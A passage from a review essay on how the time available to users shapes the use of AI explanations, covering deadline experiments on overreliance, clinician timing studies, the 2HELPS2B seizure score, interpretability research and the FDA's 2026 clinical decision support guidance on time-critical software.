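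These results are compatible if hurried people settle for the answer that takes the least effort, as the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues would suggest. With AI-before, that is usually the AI's answer. With AI-after, people already have their own answer, which Cao and colleagues found they tended to keep. Someone with only a few seconds to consider the advice may not have time to change their mind. But a deadline can also leave less time for the first answer, and people who only guessed have less reason to keep that answer. Swaroop and colleagues did not separate the two stages, which may be why overreliance with AI-after rose only slightly in their experiment.

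The timing of help also matters in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about polluted water and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Scores were 3.80 with early access and 2.75 with no access. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start tended to write worse essays than those who began alone, and they remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

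The effect of access to the chatbot depended significantly on the time available, so the best design in this experiment seems to change with time. But the chatbot helped with the task itself rather than explaining a model's output, so Zhi and colleagues' result supports the hypothesis only by analogy.

Some of the disagreement about reliance comes from the way researchers measure it. Overreliance covers only cases where the advice was bad, while weight on advice rises when people move towards any advice, good or bad. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used a less direct measure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They had 36 military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without an AI's recommendation. The AI did not explain its recommendations. They expected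 more overreliance at 4 seconds, but analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the AI. They report no effect of time on the attacks. Participants felt slightly less responsible at 4 seconds, rating themselves 71 instead of 73 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage, and other researchers have described the results differently. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of people relying less on recommendations when hurried, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both could be right, because people can follow fewer recommendations overall and still accept many incorrect ones.

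Greater reliance can also be a reasonable response to a deadline. Without a deadline, people who worked alone on the alien task scored 0.66, almost as much as the 0.70 they would have earned by always following the AI. With a deadline they scored 0.51, so following the AI had become much better than relying on their own answers. Making hurried users ignore the AI more often would probably have lowered their scores. They needed a quick way to recognise bad recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues did not test whether their one-line explanation helped with this, because everyone who received the AI's advice also received the explanation.

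## Evidence from professional practice and regulation

In experiments with deadlines, the researchers choose how many seconds participants get. Observing professionals can show how long people in a particular job actually spend on an explanation, although researchers usually have only a few volunteers and simulated cases to work with.

### How long clinicians spend

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 health professionals as they decided whether to admit ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A tool called CORONET recommended admission or discharge. For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw a plot that placed the patient among earlier ones and a bar chart of the features that had counted most.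 They had no time limit. The median times per patient were:

| | Agreed with the tool | Disagreed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

These times include reading the patient's history, vital signs and blood results, so only part of each went to the explanation. Spillner and colleagues found that laypeople showed a similar gap between agreement and disagreement.

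The explanations may not have caused the faster agreement, because the cases with explanations always came second, when participants had practised and perhaps lost interest. The rise from 61 to 84 seconds was not significant. In each half, the tool also wrongly recommended discharging one patient who needed admission. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed this advice without an explanation, and 11 followed it with one. The two patients were different, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. Still, about half the participants accepted bad advice without being under time pressure.

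In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, rated three kinds of explanation for predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Two of the clinicians, an emergency physician and an infectious disease specialist, thought aloud as they worked through ten patients each. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a chart of influential features and over 30 seconds on a decision tree. They spent 20 to 30 seconds on a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the variables depend on one another, but often skipped it because they found it hard to understand.

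Two clinicians are too few to show how long clinicians in general need. Both had at least ten years' experience, and the difference between the chart and the tree was statistically significant for only one of them. Talking also took time, and their comments on one explanation sometimes ran into the next. It is plausible that a chart is faster to read than a tree, since the reader can glance at the longest bars instead of following a path, but the measured times are only a rough guide.

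The tree was the slower explanation, but it also appealed to some of the doctors who work fastest. The emergency physician liked it because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Among the five emergency specialists, the tree was the favourite in 36% of ratings and the chart in 44%, while the five infectious disease specialists chose the chart 72% of the time. A familiar format may become quicker to read with use, as would be expected if experts can treat a whole branch as a single chunk. Bergomi and colleagues did not test whether the tree led to faster or better decisions, because every participant saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed with the prediction.

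In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward while a nurse asked them for drug doses. An AI then suggested doses and showed four explanations on the same screen. The physicians looked at the AI screen much more often when the suggestion was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase went to the suggestion itself. The average explanation received 94 fixations for unsafe suggestions and 75 for safe ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real. The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanations to find out what. Their ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they had looked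 at it, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews and questionnaires.

### What clinicians and ambulance crews ask for

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 pop-up alerts a month at one large health system, which took up about 71 hours of staff time, or about five seconds per alert. If each alert came with a feature chart that took 17 seconds to read, the charts would add about 250 hours a month. Doctors can spend longer on alerts that don't interrupt them. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 such alerts to primary care physicians. When the physician did not go straight to the patient's record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. None of these alerts included AI explanations, so these times indicate how much time is available, not how much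 an explanation needs.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia, held between February and July 2024. They were shown a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates and lists the three main factors behind each warning. Seven of the 14 asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional, and five wanted clear graphics with little text. One senior nurse began to ask for an explanation, then wondered aloud whether she wanted one.

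The participants expected explanations to help most with complicated patients and inexperienced staff, and to matter less once a tool had proved reliable. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. If the participants are right, the best explanation for the same alert may change over a few months, even though clinicians have the same amount of time to read it. An optional explanation allows for this change, but it relies on clinicians to open it when the alert is wrong, and the eye-tracking results give little reason to expect that they will.

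Ambulance crews have even less attention to spare. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical workers across the United States in June and July 2025. Fifteen feared that AI would add to their cognitive load or distract them, and four thought it might take too much time, especially if they had to check its output against another source. They need their eyes and hands to operate nearly all their current equipment, and also to care for the patient. They said that under stress they fall back on their training and fixed protocols.

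Hou and colleagues recommend that AI adapt to how urgent the call is. In a cardiac arrest or major trauma, it should collect data in the background and show nothing that the crew has to evaluate. In less urgent calls, it could offer optional help, and in the least urgent it could make suggestions. When it gives an assessment, it should briefly name the clinical signs behind it, such as low blood pressure and fever for sepsis. This design proposal fits what crews said when imagining future systems, but nobody has yet tested it in an ambulance.

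The interviews also show that how much time a person has can change during a single job. Crews look up protocols on the drive to the scene, and some use AI to review a case after delivering the patient. A designer could therefore move an explanation to a quieter moment instead of shortening it. Crews could learn how a tool works in training and see the reasons for a particular output after the call. The format of the training explanation may matter, because people in the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues who had learned a decision tree did worse when they had to use it from memory.

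### Scores that a clinician can add up

Another approach is to make the model small enough to use quickly. A sparse scoring system assigns a small whole number of points to each of a few findings, and the user adds up the points and reads off a risk. The user needs no separate explanation because they can see the whole calculation. This comes close to what Lipton called simulatability.

The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Most seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, according to *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, so staff look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used machine learning to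 choose the findings and their points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief runs of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

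Suppose a patient has had a seizure before (1 point) and the EEG shows repeating discharges on one side (1 point) at more than two per second (1 point). The total is 3, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. Without the earlier seizure, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%. If the EEG also showed brief runs of rhythmic discharges, the original total would rise to 5 and the risk to 88%. The published risks follow the formula

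risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − score)),

so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by *e*, or about 2.7. The clinician needs only the addition and a short table of risks.

Struck and colleagues reported an area under the curve of 0.82, which means that about 82% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, later applied the score to 670 short recordings from an intensive care unit, where an earlier seizure was the most common risk factor. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* extends it to two outcomes it was not designed to predict, whether patients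 wake up and whether they die in hospital.

The score saves less time than the simple addition suggests, because someone first has to make the recording, which took 20 minutes for each routine EEG in one Swiss trial, and a trained reader has to recognise the patterns. The accuracy figures for its predictions don't show how quickly clinicians use the score or whether it improves their decisions.

A good score may suit users with plenty of time as well as those in a hurry, which would weaken the hypothesis about time. Time would then affect the choice only where a small model loses accuracy, or where the user wants to know something the score leaves out, such as why those patterns precede seizures.

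### Users with hours

Data scientists can usually study a model without a patient waiting for the answer. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to learn how they use two popular tools to find problems in data and models. One tool displays generalized additive models, and the other, SHAP, calculates how much each feature contributed to an output. SHAP also produced CORONET's bar chart and the chart in Pavia.

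The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study did not vary the time available, so it does not show whether more time would have helped. But a person who misunderstands what a bar in a chart measures can examine it for an hour and become more confident in the wrong reading. Training, or a way to test one's interpretation against the model, might help more than extra time alone.

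Researchers who study the internal workings of language models can test their interpretations. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that traces how concepts inside a model influence one another as it produces an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

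Anthropic reported in March 2025 that understanding such a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Software drew the circuit, so most of that time went into interpreting it. Anthropic expected that longer prompts would require better methods and perhaps help from AI. Such help may have reduced the hours since then, so the figure may be out of date.

A few hours is several hundred times the 17 seconds that the Pavia clinicians spent on a chart. The comparison fits the 2017 contrast between the bedside and the laboratory, but here too the two groups had different goals. The researchers were also producing the explanation. Once they had found the step through Texas, they could describe it in a sentence that anyone can read in a few seconds. Designers therefore need to distinguish the time it takes to find an explanation from the time it takes to understand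 it.

### When a regulator considers time too short

In the United States, the time a clinician has can affect how the law treats software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
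2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these criteria can still reach patients, but the FDA may require a review before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance is not binding, and developers may propose other ways to meet the law.

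The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendations". It adds that people over-rely on automated suggestions more in urgent situations. The deadline experiments only partly support this claim, because time pressure made people rely on AI more in some experiments and less in others.

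The agency previously dealt with time under the third criterion. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the 2022 guidance required that software meeting that criterion not be intended to support time-critical decisions. The law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. The version of 6 January 2026 moved the issue of time-critical decisions to the fourth criterion but kept some of the old wording, according to an article in the National Law Review. The revision of 29 January deleted leftover references to it.

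Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software remains the same. The reasoning is clearer, however, because the guidance no longer treats urgency under the third criterion, where it counted against the kind of recommendation the software gave. Urgency now falls under the fourth criterion because it limits what a clinician can check, which is also why Doshi-Velez and Kim put time on their list.

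They responded to a shortage of time with a different explanation, whereas the FDA responds with oversight, whatever the explanation looks like. This oversight can cover even software that uses a simple score. In one of the agency's examples, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The FDA counts this software as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical.

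The FDA can count software as a device even when clinicians have plenty of time. Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, when the clinician has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA counts it as a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its data or the variables that most influenced its suggestions. For software that can qualify as a non-device, the guidance recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, much as the Australian clinicians asked.

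In the FDA's best-known example, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for this software. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it. The example appears under the third criterion, and the guidance doesn't explain the difference. Hardian Health interprets the example as a case of time-critical use.

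If that is right, the example mixes up how soon an event may happen with how long a clinician has to read. A doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk of an event in the next 24 hours might have to act at once, or might have an hour to check the reasons, far longer than the clinicians in Pavia spent on a feature chart. Urgency may still justify oversight because there is less time to correct a mistake, but that argument is about risk, not about whether anyone can review the explanation.

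Covington complains that the FDA has still not said when a decision is time-critical, a question the 2022 guidance had already raised. The National Law Review article warns that the term could cover many health care settings. The FDA applies the term to software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating, and to software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate. But it says software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood results can avoid regulation if the clinician can review the basis for the suggestion. These examples narrow the term a little, but a developer can't tell from them how many minutes or hours a clinician must have to decide.
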